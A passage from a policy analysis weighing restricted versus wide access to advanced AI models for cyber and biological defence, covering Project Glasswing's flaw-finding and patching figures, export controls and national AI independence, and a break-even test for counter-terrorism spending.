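The formula also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If their tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better, because they have already found more of what attackers discover. There is now some evidence of this overlap. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic increasingly sees different people finding the same flaw and no longer expects a flaw to stay secret for months. From January 2027, it will therefore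 publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to the software's developer, instead of 90. The overlap helps defenders who repair their software quickly, but those who need 60 days will be worse off under the new deadline.

### Organisations that are slow to repair

We can learn little from the formula about organisations that hardly defend themselves, which Murphy and Stone (2025) call "trailing-edge organizations" in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. They run old software, employ few security staff and often leave known flaws unfixed. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

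Many such organisations have escaped serious attacks because there were too few skilled attackers to target them all. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this protection by making each attack cheaper. AI also shortens the time between the release of a fix and an attack on those who haven't installed it. One of the pair used Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model, to exploit several serious published flaws within hours.

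The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how much damage a rogue state can do with a flaw that already has a patch. The software locked hundreds of thousands of computers, demanded ransoms and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Investigators attributed it to North Korea. The attackers did not have to discover the flaw, because the US National Security Agency had known about it for years and hackers had leaked the agency's method, so America's lead in hacking ended up helping North Korea. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but the victims had not installed it.

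A large budget doesn't guarantee quick repairs either. In March 2017 the US government warned the credit agency Equifax about a flaw in its software. Staff repaired most systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers, whom Murphy and Stone identify as Chinese state hackers, used that application to steal the records of about 148 million Americans, and the company took 76 days to notice. AI that inventories a company's software could have found the forgotten application. But auditors had told Equifax years earlier to keep an accurate inventory, and it hadn't.

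According to Woodward and Rogoyski, IBM found that organisations using AI extensively for security saved an average of more than $2 million per breach. This figure may overstate AI's contribution, because organisations that buy such tools are probably better run in other ways too.

Trailing-edge organisations can benefit without using AI themselves. If Microsoft uses a strong model to find and repair a flaw in Windows, every customer who installs the update is safer. This is the best reason to give makers of widely used software early access to such models, although customers still have to install the updates.

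### Why biology is different

Even the fastest biological defences take much longer than a software patch. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after researchers published the virus's genome, and vaccinating most people took much longer.

Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested pathogens as a subject for future work, but their result for software doesn't obviously carry over. It depends on defenders eventually being able to close every route of attack. A program has a limited number of flaws, but a vaccine against one virus may do nothing against another, and an attacker could choose or alter the virus with the available vaccines in mind. Better ventilation and protective masks come closer to closing every route because they work against many airborne diseases at once, but they are slow and expensive to put in place everywhere.

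Biological attacks remain harder to carry out than cyberattacks because they need a laboratory and practical skill. A successful biological attack is therefore less likely, but defending against one is much slower.

### Four policies on access

Developers and governments have four main choices about who may use an advanced model.

| Policy | Who gains access | Who loses access | Is it reversible? | Who pays? |
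|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release of the weights | Anyone with enough hardware, including attackers | Nobody | No, because copies remain in circulation | The developer pays for training, and victims bear the cost of misuse |
| General sale with safeguards | Customers in the countries the company serves | People in other countries, and defenders whose requests the model refuses | Yes, though users keep what they have learned | Customers, and the developer for safeguards |
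| Early access for chosen defenders | Organisations that the developer or government approves | Everyone else, until a wider release | Yes | The developer, its partners and the people who repair the flaws |
| Denial abroad | Domestic users and any exempt foreigners | Other foreign users, including defenders | Legally yes, but lost trust may not return | Exporters and foreign defenders |

A developer can combine these policies, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it put Fable on general sale and reserved Mythos for chosen defenders. The government tried to deny access abroad with its order that month.

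General sale of advanced AI depends on safeguards that are hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said the company still knew of no safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos to the public. The company released Fable a week later. It may have been finishing the safeguards when the paper came out, but outsiders had little chance to check them before the release.

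Safeguards can also obstruct defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders found leading models often refused their requests. An attacker with an open-weight model doesn't have this problem.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version.

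Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone may read and reuse the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain it. The model found 6,202 apparent flaws that it rated as serious. Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws and that 1,094 were serious. The model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overrated its severity.

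Repairs were much slower. By May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14 percent. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average almost certainly excludes flaws that nobody has patched yet.

Later figures show a similar gap. In October Anthropic reported that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July and that its own open-source scans had found 5,500 more by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. It rated more than 33,000 of them serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partner figures came from 33 organisations and that developers had released more than 9,300 patches. If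 each patch fixed a different serious flaw, about 24,000 serious flaws remained. The true number could be lower, because one patch can fix several flaws and a company can repair its own servers without releasing a patch.

Open-source projects seem to have done worst. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public list of findings. By November the list had 37,966 entries, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. The list had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

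The 217 fixes are less than 1 percent of the findings, but that share is too harsh a measure of maintainers, who can't repair flaws they don't know about. Anthropic also warned in May that it had probably missed some patches that developers released unannounced. At that time it could still explain the low number of fixes by saying that the usual 90 days for repairs had hardly begun, but by November those 90 days had passed for the early reports.

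In June, security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic agrees that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, but says Mythos finds subtler ones and is better at exploiting them. The public can't easily settle the dispute while the details are secret, but publishing them before developers release patches would help attackers.

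The best result for repairs came from a model that Anthropic sold commercially. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, business customers used the tool with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this to the companies repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. If that is right, the number of people available for repairs may matter more than having the best model, and paying open-source maintainers could be a cheap way to improve security.

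### Who was left out?

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare organisations. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 members were at most about a thousandth of that number, but they protected far more people than this fraction suggests because Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others use. For most of them, it thought a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

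The October expansion opened Mythos to more security teams at three levels of access. Individual maintainers and researchers can apply for the first level, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Only organisations can apply for the second, which also allows authorised test attacks. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each of those organisations. A foreign electricity company could therefore need US approval to test its own network with the least restricted models.

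OpenAI has taken a similar approach with Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders, which it expanded in August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, the company also introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber as part of the less restricted Daybreak Red level, to find unknown flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them. OpenAI argued in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that trusted defenders should have strong models before attackers use them at scale.

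The company then set stricter limits on GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under its own safety rules. On 1 September it said that Astra would soon be available, but that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking functions (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Other approved defenders would get access later through Daybreak Blue.

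The testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them, according to Fortune (2026). There appears to be no public count of what they found or fixed, so it is hard to tell whether the delay made anyone safer. Fortune also reports that OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue. A company that sells security tools and also decides who may use them has a reason to favour large customers, and trailing-edge organisations are the least likely to get access.

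### Selling American AI abroad

Governments face a similar choice about whether to restrict foreign countries' access to advanced AI or help it spread. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes three visions for American AI exports: control, diffusion and leverage.

Supporters of control would keep advanced chips, large data centres and the weights of the best models within a small group of close allies. They worry that a less friendly government could steal weights from a data centre on its territory or seize the building. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015, and Winter-Levy notes that spying would be easier on a government's own soil. Having more countries at the frontier could also make the race faster and less careful. This view is most convincing to people who expect dramatic advances within a few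 years, because even a short lead would then matter greatly.

Supporters of diffusion would sell American AI widely and quickly. They expect AI to spread slowly through economies, as electricity did, so they think a country gains more from using it well than from having it first. They also warn that export controls create competitors. They argue that when Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, it mainly deprived British companies of foreign customers and helped other countries catch up. Many American technology companies support diffusion, and they would profit from it.

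Supporters of leverage would trade access to chips for concessions. A country that wanted chips might have to guard model weights, check who rents its computers or stop buying from Huawei. Such bargaining takes time, and the United States can overestimate its bargaining power. The licences for Microsoft's deal with the Emirati company G42 took so long that, according to Emirati sources, China cited the delay as proof that the United States was an unreliable partner.

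The Trump administration has promoted the spread of American AI more than its predecessor did, though it has also used export controls. In July 2025, alongside its AI Action Plan, it issued an executive order creating a programme to export American AI. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models and applications, and the government can support the ones it selects with diplomacy and finance. The order's premise is that America becomes safer when other countries rely on its technology rather than its adversaries'.

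Exporting American AI can make misuse easier to stop. An American company can watch for misuse of a service it runs and close accounts, as Anthropic did with Iranian propagandists, but nobody can do so once a user has downloaded a Chinese model. Sales also give Washington influence over the countries that buy. But if an export package includes open-weight American models, the developer can't monitor how people use those either.

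The premise is much weaker as a response to terrorists. Boko Haram used American chatbots even though their developers wanted to exclude such groups. A terrorist who prefers a Chinese open-weight model can download it even if every company in his country buys American AI. American exports could reduce Chinese developers' income and perhaps their future releases, but there is little evidence of how large that effect would be.

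### Weighing access against restriction

The best reason to spread AI is that most defenders will never be on a list of trusted partners. Selling a model widely reaches the local governments, small software companies and volunteers that such a list would miss. Restrictions can also push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers. Winter-Levy reports that Saudi Arabia, after facing limits on American chips, worked more closely with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Saudi Arabia may have had other motives for the investment, but supporters of diffusion predict this kind of result.

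Supporters of restriction can reply that access to advanced AI doesn't give organisations the staff they need to use it. If trailing-edge organisations can't install existing patches, a model that finds thousands more flaws could make them less safe. Supporters can also argue that selling a model widely, with safeguards, provides many of the benefits of wide access without publishing the weights. The patches that companies made with Claude Opus 4.7 support this.

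The best reason to restrict AI is that some mistakes are permanent. A developer can relax limits that prove too strict, but it can't recall published weights. For the worst attacks, a policy that stops 99 attackers out of 100 could still fail, because one success may be enough.

Supporters of wider access can answer that one developer's restriction lasts only until another releases something similar. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Most cyberattacks also do limited damage, and Slayton's account of Stuxnet suggests that destroying machinery takes much more than a flaw in a program. For hacking, restricted access is therefore most useful when it has an end date and the developer or government pays for repairs in the meantime.

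That answer is less persuasive for biology, where a few extra months do little to prepare a population and a contagious disease could spread far beyond its first victims. Restrictions on biological help also hinder defenders less. Almost every organisation has software to protect, but few laboratories need a model's help with dangerous viruses, and a developer could realistically check most of those laboratories before giving them access.

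## How do export controls lead other countries to invest in their own AI?

A country that controls something others need can withhold it, and countries that fear this may pay for a substitute. Export controls on AI therefore give foreign governments a reason to invest that has little to do with terrorists or rogue states. A government can have this reason to invest even when the controls aren't aimed at it. Britain and France can buy American AI chips without a licence, but the order of June 2026 convinced many of their politicians that they relied too heavily on American models.

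### Chokepoints

Much of the world's business passes through a few hubs. Banks in most countries send payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging service, because nearly every other bank already uses it. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argued that a state with legal power over such a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). The state also needs an agency that can give companies orders. The United States had one for finance, in the Treasury, but in 2019 it had none that could make internet companies cut off a foreign country. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic suggests it now claims such a power over AI developers.

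Using a network's chokepoint against other countries encourages them to leave the network. Farrell and Newman expected countries to stay in a network only while its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They thought America's allies could do more damage by leaving than its rivals could, because allies are better able to build alternatives. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, European officials began to explore ways to finance trade outside the American financial system.

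The theory does not fit AI exactly. A bank can't easily leave SWIFT on its own, because other banks would not receive its messages, but a company can replace one AI model with another in days and may lose only some quality. Building a new frontier developer is extremely expensive, so a threatened cut-off is likely to send most users to an existing competitor, and only a few governments will try to create their own developer.

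China and some of America's partners respond to export controls by investing heavily in their own AI. Rogue states don't respond this way. North Korea, for example, trades little with the outside world and has no realistic way to pay for a frontier developer, so chip controls hardly change its plans.

### The precedent of satellite navigation

The United States owns the Global Positioning System (GPS) and for years deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. It ended this practice on 2 May 2000 and said it did not intend to resume it, according to *Selective Availability*, a US government page. But it also said its armed forces would develop ways to deny the signal in particular regions, so other countries' access still depended on American decisions.

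European governments went ahead with their own system, Galileo, which they had approved in 1999 and expected to work by 2008. The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme’s Development and Validation Phase* (2009) judged the programme's management inadequate. By then Galileo was five years late and €2.25 billion over its projected cost of €3.33 billion, according to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Lambastes Galileo Satellite Navigation Program*. ITS International's *Europe’s satellite projects late and over budget* later put the total cost at $11 billion and the expected completion date at 2021, thirteen years late.

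Russia restored its GLONASS system, and China built BeiDou, which reached global coverage in 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of the three systems at tens of billions of dollars. GLONASS is weak evidence for the effect of American control, because the Soviet Union began launching its satellites in 1982 for military use. China also had an obvious military reason not to depend on GPS. Europe is the better example, since it paid for a substitute despite decades of alliance with the United States.

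Galileo was still useful when it arrived in 2021 instead of 2008, because ships still needed to know their position. An AI model that arrived thirteen years late would be worthless for most purposes. A government can simply maintain a satellite system once it is built, but to stay at the frontier of AI it has to keep paying for new models, each much more expensive than the last.

### How much independence can a country buy?

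In August 2026 Woodward and Rogoyski argued that most countries should not try to build frontier models but should make sure they always have a usable one. Their argument starts with cyber defence, where defenders increasingly need strong models because attackers have them. The US government can withdraw American models within days, but attackers would keep their access through open-weight models and false accounts, so a country could lose its best defensive tools while its enemies kept theirs. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that this danger lies mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software.

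Almost no country can be fully independent in AI. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. Even these two leaders depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chips or the machines that make them.

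Partial independence is much cheaper than full independence. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to run open-weight or licensed models for its government and critical infrastructure on computers it controls. Legal control over its data, with the power to audit AI systems, would cost little. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. Testing models and training people to operate them would cost tens of millions a year. A small country could probably start on all of this for about a tenth of the price of one large computing cluster.

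They also give practical advice:

- Use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback.
- Store the fallback's weights at home, own enough chips to run it, and practise switching to it.
- Share the cost with other countries. India, for example, has a supercomputer with American chips and Emirati financing.
- Negotiate with producer governments for published criteria, advance notice and exemptions for allies.
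- Keep paying for ordinary security, which they think almost certainly buys more protection today than training a model would.

Relying on open-weight models as a fallback also carries political risk. In July 2026, after reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, the Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and companies to defend access to them. A coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta also defended open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington. China could also stop its companies from publishing their best models. Stored copies would remain usable after either decision, but they would gradually fall behind newer models.

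Woodward and Rogoyski answer three objections. The first is that countries need not fear controls on models because they will fail, as the controls on encryption did. They reply that controls can fail slowly and do harm in the meantime. That is true, but the reply applies mainly to countries without the chips or staff to run an open-weight model, because a country that could fall back on one would be only months behind in hacking capability.

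Another objection is that AI's hacking ability may level off, which would let cheaper models catch up. In British government tests, the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as its counterpart eighteen months earlier. There has been no sign of leveling off since. In September, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for hacking for the first time.

The last objection is that the June order was an aberration. The paper replies that governments tend to reuse a power once they have demonstrated it. The evidence since the order is mixed, because no second order of this kind has become public but the Commerce Department still claims power over remote access. The paper is a draft that has not been peer reviewed, and it acknowledges that it generalises from one episode.

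### What did governments do after June 2026?

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, but his first response was to negotiate. On 17 June he led talks with G7 leaders and technology executives on supplying the best models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the order, issued three days earlier, as a step towards making such cut-offs normal and proposed measures to give Europe more autonomy.

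The demand for independence came from across the political spectrum. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, names Gabriel Attal, from Macron's party, and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders. Tom’s Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic’s Fable 5 AI models* reports that public figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure. But IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* points out that Americans lost access too, and argues that the order was probably a clumsy safety measure rather than an attack on Europe. That may well be right, but European users such as hospitals still lose access to the models they use.

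Some customers may simply change suppliers. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington research centre, wrote that European and Asian customers were already looking for other suppliers and that China was their only realistic alternative. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also says countries may turn to Chinese AI. Lewis gives no sales figures to support his claim, and Chinese models were already attractive because they are cheap and anyone can download them.

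Most of the large budgets date from before the order. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) cites a study that found national AI strategies in 43 of 68 countries. The European Union announced its €200 billion investment plan in 2025, and the United Arab Emirates has been investing heavily since early 2024. Britain published a £1.1 billion hardware plan in June 2026, but the order is unlikely to have caused it, because a plan of that size takes more than a few weeks to prepare. The clearest early effect of the order was political support for existing plans, though the order may still lead to larger budgets later.

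### Britain, the European Union and the Emirates compared

The figures for money and capacity in the table come from Woodward and Rogoyski. The last column applies if American companies stop supplying models, chips and support but existing machines keep working.

| Programme | Money | Computing capacity | What could keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £2 billion for public computing, £500 million for domestic firms, £1.1 billion for hardware (some of this may overlap) | About 21 exaFLOPS of public AI capacity, with a twentyfold expansion planned by 2030 | Open-weight models on the Isambard-AI supercomputer |
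| European Union | A target of €200 billion, including private money | Four or five planned sites with about 100,000 chips each | Open-weight models on existing computers, and on the new sites if their chips arrive first |
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | A planned campus of five gigawatts | Its own Falcon models and other open-weight models, on chips that it controls |

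Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and draws about five megawatts. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for each copy of its Kimi K3 model, so Isambard-AI could run 85 copies if researchers used it for nothing else. That would be valuable in an emergency, because each copy can serve many people at once. But a single cluster for training frontier models draws about 25 to 35 times as much power, and Britain doesn't claim that its investment will make it equal to the leading developers.

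The European sites would be large enough to train serious models, but together they would have 400,000 to 500,000 chips, fewer than the about 550,000 in Colossus 2, which belongs to the American company SpaceXAI. Europe would also have to import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's.

The Emirates have spent the most of the three and may have gained the least independence. To get American chips, they accepted US export conditions and limits on their cooperation with China. American companies would also have to obey a US order in any part of the campus they ran. The Emirates gained early access to a great deal of computing power, but the arrangement leaves them more exposed to a cut-off.

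In a CNAS index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, about 70 percent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. Many countries have therefore gone from depending on American cloud services to depending on American chips. This still helps in one way, because a government can switch off a cloud service overnight but cannot easily do the same to chips already in another country's data centre.

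### How much of China's investment did the controls cause?

China has the largest programme to replace American technology, and it started before the chip controls. According to Aaronson, China made AI a top national priority in 2015 and followed with a detailed plan for the industry in 2017. American officials then treated those plans as a security threat, so each country's policy gave the other a reason to go further.

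In 2018 the United States barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, from buying American parts. Farrell and Newman judged that this had apparently led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

China's state chip fund offers a rough way to separate the country's earlier investment plans from its response to export controls. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or nearly $100 billion in all. A fifth of the money came before the ZTE ban, and half came after the controls of October 2022. China would probably have raised more money in 2024 anyway, since it had been raising a round every five years. If the third round had grown by the same proportion as the second, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. On that crude comparison, the 2022 controls account for only about 44 billion yuan of the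 third round. However, the ZTE ban may have enlarged the second round, and the fund is only one part of Chinese spending on chips.

The controls probably affected chip buyers more than the Chinese state's plans, because they pushed AI companies that preferred Nvidia's chips towards Huawei. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes Huawei's efforts to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that China wants to make nearly every major part of that chain at home.

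The Cairo Review also argues that the idea of controlling computing power began with general worries about misuse, including by terrorists, and came to focus on China in about 2021 and 2022. If so, a policy designed partly to stop groups that could never build their own chips was later aimed at the country most able to build them.

Chatham House concludes that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. That is probably correct, but a temporary chokepoint can still matter while China struggles to make enough advanced chips. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* says that a Chinese model released in June 2026, reportedly trained on Chinese chips, may equal Mythos at hacking. If this refers to GLM-5.2, which came out that month, the comparison looks too generous, because GLM-5.2 only matched older American models in British tests. Training on Chinese chips would still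 be a sign that the controls are becoming less effective.

### More producers and more places to steal from

If several countries can run capable models, one government's export restrictions will disrupt fewer hospitals, banks and power companies. The United States would also have less power to pressure its allies, which the allies would see as a benefit, though the US government might not.

More frontier developers would mean more places from which a dangerous model could leak. Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one theft is about 10 percent with two developers and about 40 percent with ten. New national developers might also be less secure than established ones. A terrorist group or North Korea would need the weights from only one developer. A government might also publish its model's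 weights to win foreign users, which would make theft unnecessary.

The risk depends on what a country builds. Training a new model with dangerous abilities, or storing a licensed copy of a private model, gives thieves something new to steal. Running a published model on a national computer adds almost no risk, because thieves can already download the model. The cheaper forms of independence that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend are therefore mostly the safer ones.

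Independence also weakens the panopticon effect. If more users move to models that run on national or private computers, someone other than the American developers will have to watch for misuse.

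## Does the threat justify the spending?

The danger from terrorist groups and rogue states is a good reason to spend more on testing AI models, guarding their weights, repairing software and detecting disease. The much larger sums that go to data centres, chip factories and military AI do little to stop a small group, so they need another justification, which is usually competition with China.

### What would the money buy?

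"National AI investment" can mean at least eight kinds of spending. The table describes what each would do against rogue actors and gives an example of American public money for it. The military figures are requests for the 2027 fiscal year, from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The research figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. The other amounts are older and approximate, so they indicate scale rather than current budgets.

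| Kind of spending | Effect on rogue actors | Example of US public money |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier research | Earlier warning of new dangers, but little delay if others copy the results | $5.1 billion in grants for AI of all kinds in 2024 |
| Data centres and power | Computing power for defenders, but no obstacle to a group with a few servers | $46 billion requested for military AI infrastructure |
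| Chip factories | Almost none | $39 billion in subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022, over several years |
| Military AI | Some help against drones and armed groups | $53.6 billion requested for drones and defences against them |
| Model testing | Tells defenders what attackers may soon be able to do | Up to $10 million for the federal AI testing institute in 2024 |
| Security of weights | Makes theft harder, especially for North Korea | Developers pay for most of it |
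| Cyber repair | Removes flaws, whichever model the attacker uses | About $3 billion for the civilian cybersecurity agency in 2024 |
| Biological detection and screening | Makes an attack harder to prepare and quicker to notice | About $80 million a year for air samplers in large cities |

The research grants pay for very little frontier AI research. About four-fifths of the money comes from the health department and the National Science Foundation, and the average grant since 2013 has been about $710,000. A grant of that size can support a university project but not the training of a frontier model.

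The $46 billion would pay for large shared computing systems, regional centres near military commands and small portable units. The Department of War's main complaint is that its units buy chips separately and end up with clusters that don't connect. The new computers could run models that look for flaws in government software, which would help defend against any attacker, but they wouldn't stop a group from running an open-weight model on three servers of its own.

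The drone request includes $14.4 billion to defend more than 250 sites against unmanned attacks. This spending has the clearest use against terrorists, since Juelich found that AI had helped Boko Haram mount coordinated drone attacks. The Department also wants $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" but keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't judge whom it would deter.

Another $20 billion or more would go to cyber capabilities, according to the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026). That money is for military operations and for protecting weapons, the Department's networks and its suppliers, so a small hospital with old software would get no direct help from it.

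Congress may not approve all of this. The administration sought the $46 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. House appropriators called that strategy "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) reported in mid-October that Congress had passed neither a reconciliation bill nor the final regular budget, and that reconciliation's prospects were tenuous.

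### What does public money add?

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Federal grants, contracts and similar agreements for AI came to about $5.9 billion in 2024, or about 2 percent of the private total. The federal figure probably leaves out classified work and AI that agencies buy as part of larger purchases, but private investment is still far larger.

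An extra $10 billion a year of public money would add only 3.5 percent to American private investment in AI, and a 10 percent rise in private investment would add nearly three times as much. American private investment was also 23 times China's, though Stanford HAI warns that this comparison understates Chinese spending, because government funds put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Another $10 billion is therefore unlikely to decide which country leads.

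The $46 billion request is substantial, equal to about 16 percent of one year's private investment. But the Department wants the money for military work, and private companies would still develop most frontier models.

Public money adds more where companies have little reason to pay. If a thief steals a model's weights and uses them to attack a hospital, the developer bears only part of the harm, so it will probably spend less on security than the public wants. Few investors will pay volunteers to repair free software or fund a network of air samplers. A company that tests its own model also has a stake in the result, which is a good reason to fund independent testers.

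### The break-even test

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, have spent years checking whether counter-terrorism spending is worth its cost. Their test, which Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied to American security budgets, has four variables. A measure is worth paying for if

cost ≤ yearly probability of an attack × loss from the attack × share of the risk removed.

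The probability is the chance of a successful attack without the new measure. The loss includes deaths, which they value at the usual $6 million to $7 million each, and damage to property and business. Since the probability is usually the hardest number to estimate, they work backwards, dividing the cost of the measure by the loss and by the share of risk it removes. The result is the lowest probability at which the measure breaks even.

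They first applied the test to the increase in American spending on domestic counter-terrorism. This spending was $75 billion a year higher than before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they assumed that the increase halved the risk. To justify it, there would have to be 30 attacks a year like the London bombings of 2005 without counter-terrorism measures, each causing losses of up to $5 billion. For attacks like that of 11 September, with losses of about $200 billion each, there would have to be three every four years. They concluded that the increase was probably too large. The FBI's counter-terrorism budget of $3 billion was much easier to justify. If the FBI removed 90 percent of the risk, its budget would be justified even if there would otherwise be only one attack on the scale of 11 September every 60 years.

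Suppose a government spends an extra $10 billion a year on AI to guard against an attack that would cost $1 trillion. That is roughly the loss Mueller and Stewart cite for an atomic bomb in a major port. If the spending removes a fifth of the risk, the lowest probability that justifies it is

$10 billion ÷ ($1 trillion × 0.2) = 0.05.

The spending would be justified only if the yearly probability of an attack were at least 5 percent, or one attack every 20 years on average. If the loss were ten times larger, the threshold would be 0.5 percent, or one attack every 200 years. The next table gives the results for other assumptions, all with spending of $10 billion a year.

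| Share of risk removed | Loss of $200 billion | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 25 percent a year | 5 percent a year | 0.5 percent a year |
| 5 percent | One attack a year | 20 percent a year | 2 percent a year |
| 1 percent | Five attacks a year | One attack a year | 10 percent a year |

The record of terrorism gives little support for a yearly probability of 5 percent. The attacks of 11 September were the most destructive terrorist attacks in history, and they cost about $200 billion. A probability of 0.5 percent is harder to dismiss, because a few decades of records are too short to rule out an attack that happens once every 200 years on average. AI may also have changed the odds. A loss of $10 trillion is not absurd for an epidemic. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States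 about $16 trillion.

Assuming that the spending removes a fifth of the risk is generous for data centres or frontier research, since other developers may copy each advance. If it removed only 1 percent, even a $10 trillion attack would need a yearly probability of 10 percent to justify the spending.

Cheaper, more specific measures are easier to justify. Suppose a government spends $500 million a year on screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks, and this removes 5 percent of the risk of a $1 trillion biological attack. The required probability is then 1 percent instead of 5. These numbers are also invented, but a programme that costs a twentieth as much can remove far less of the risk and still be better value. Detecting outbreaks early also helps against natural diseases, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

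Mueller and Stewart similarly argued in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) that anyone who thinks nuclear terrorism is likely should spend money on preventing it, rather than tens of billions a year on general protection. By the same reasoning, someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to start an epidemic should first pay for biological defences.

Supporters of AI investment can rightly reply that a data centre has many uses, so its whole cost should not be counted against one threat. If protection from rogue actors accounts for a tenth of a $10 billion programme's purpose, the test should include only $1 billion of the cost. With a loss of $1 trillion and a fifth of the risk removed, the probability needed to justify that cost falls to 0.5 percent. But the threat then justifies only a tenth of the budget, and the government needs other reasons for the rest.

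### When nobody knows the probability

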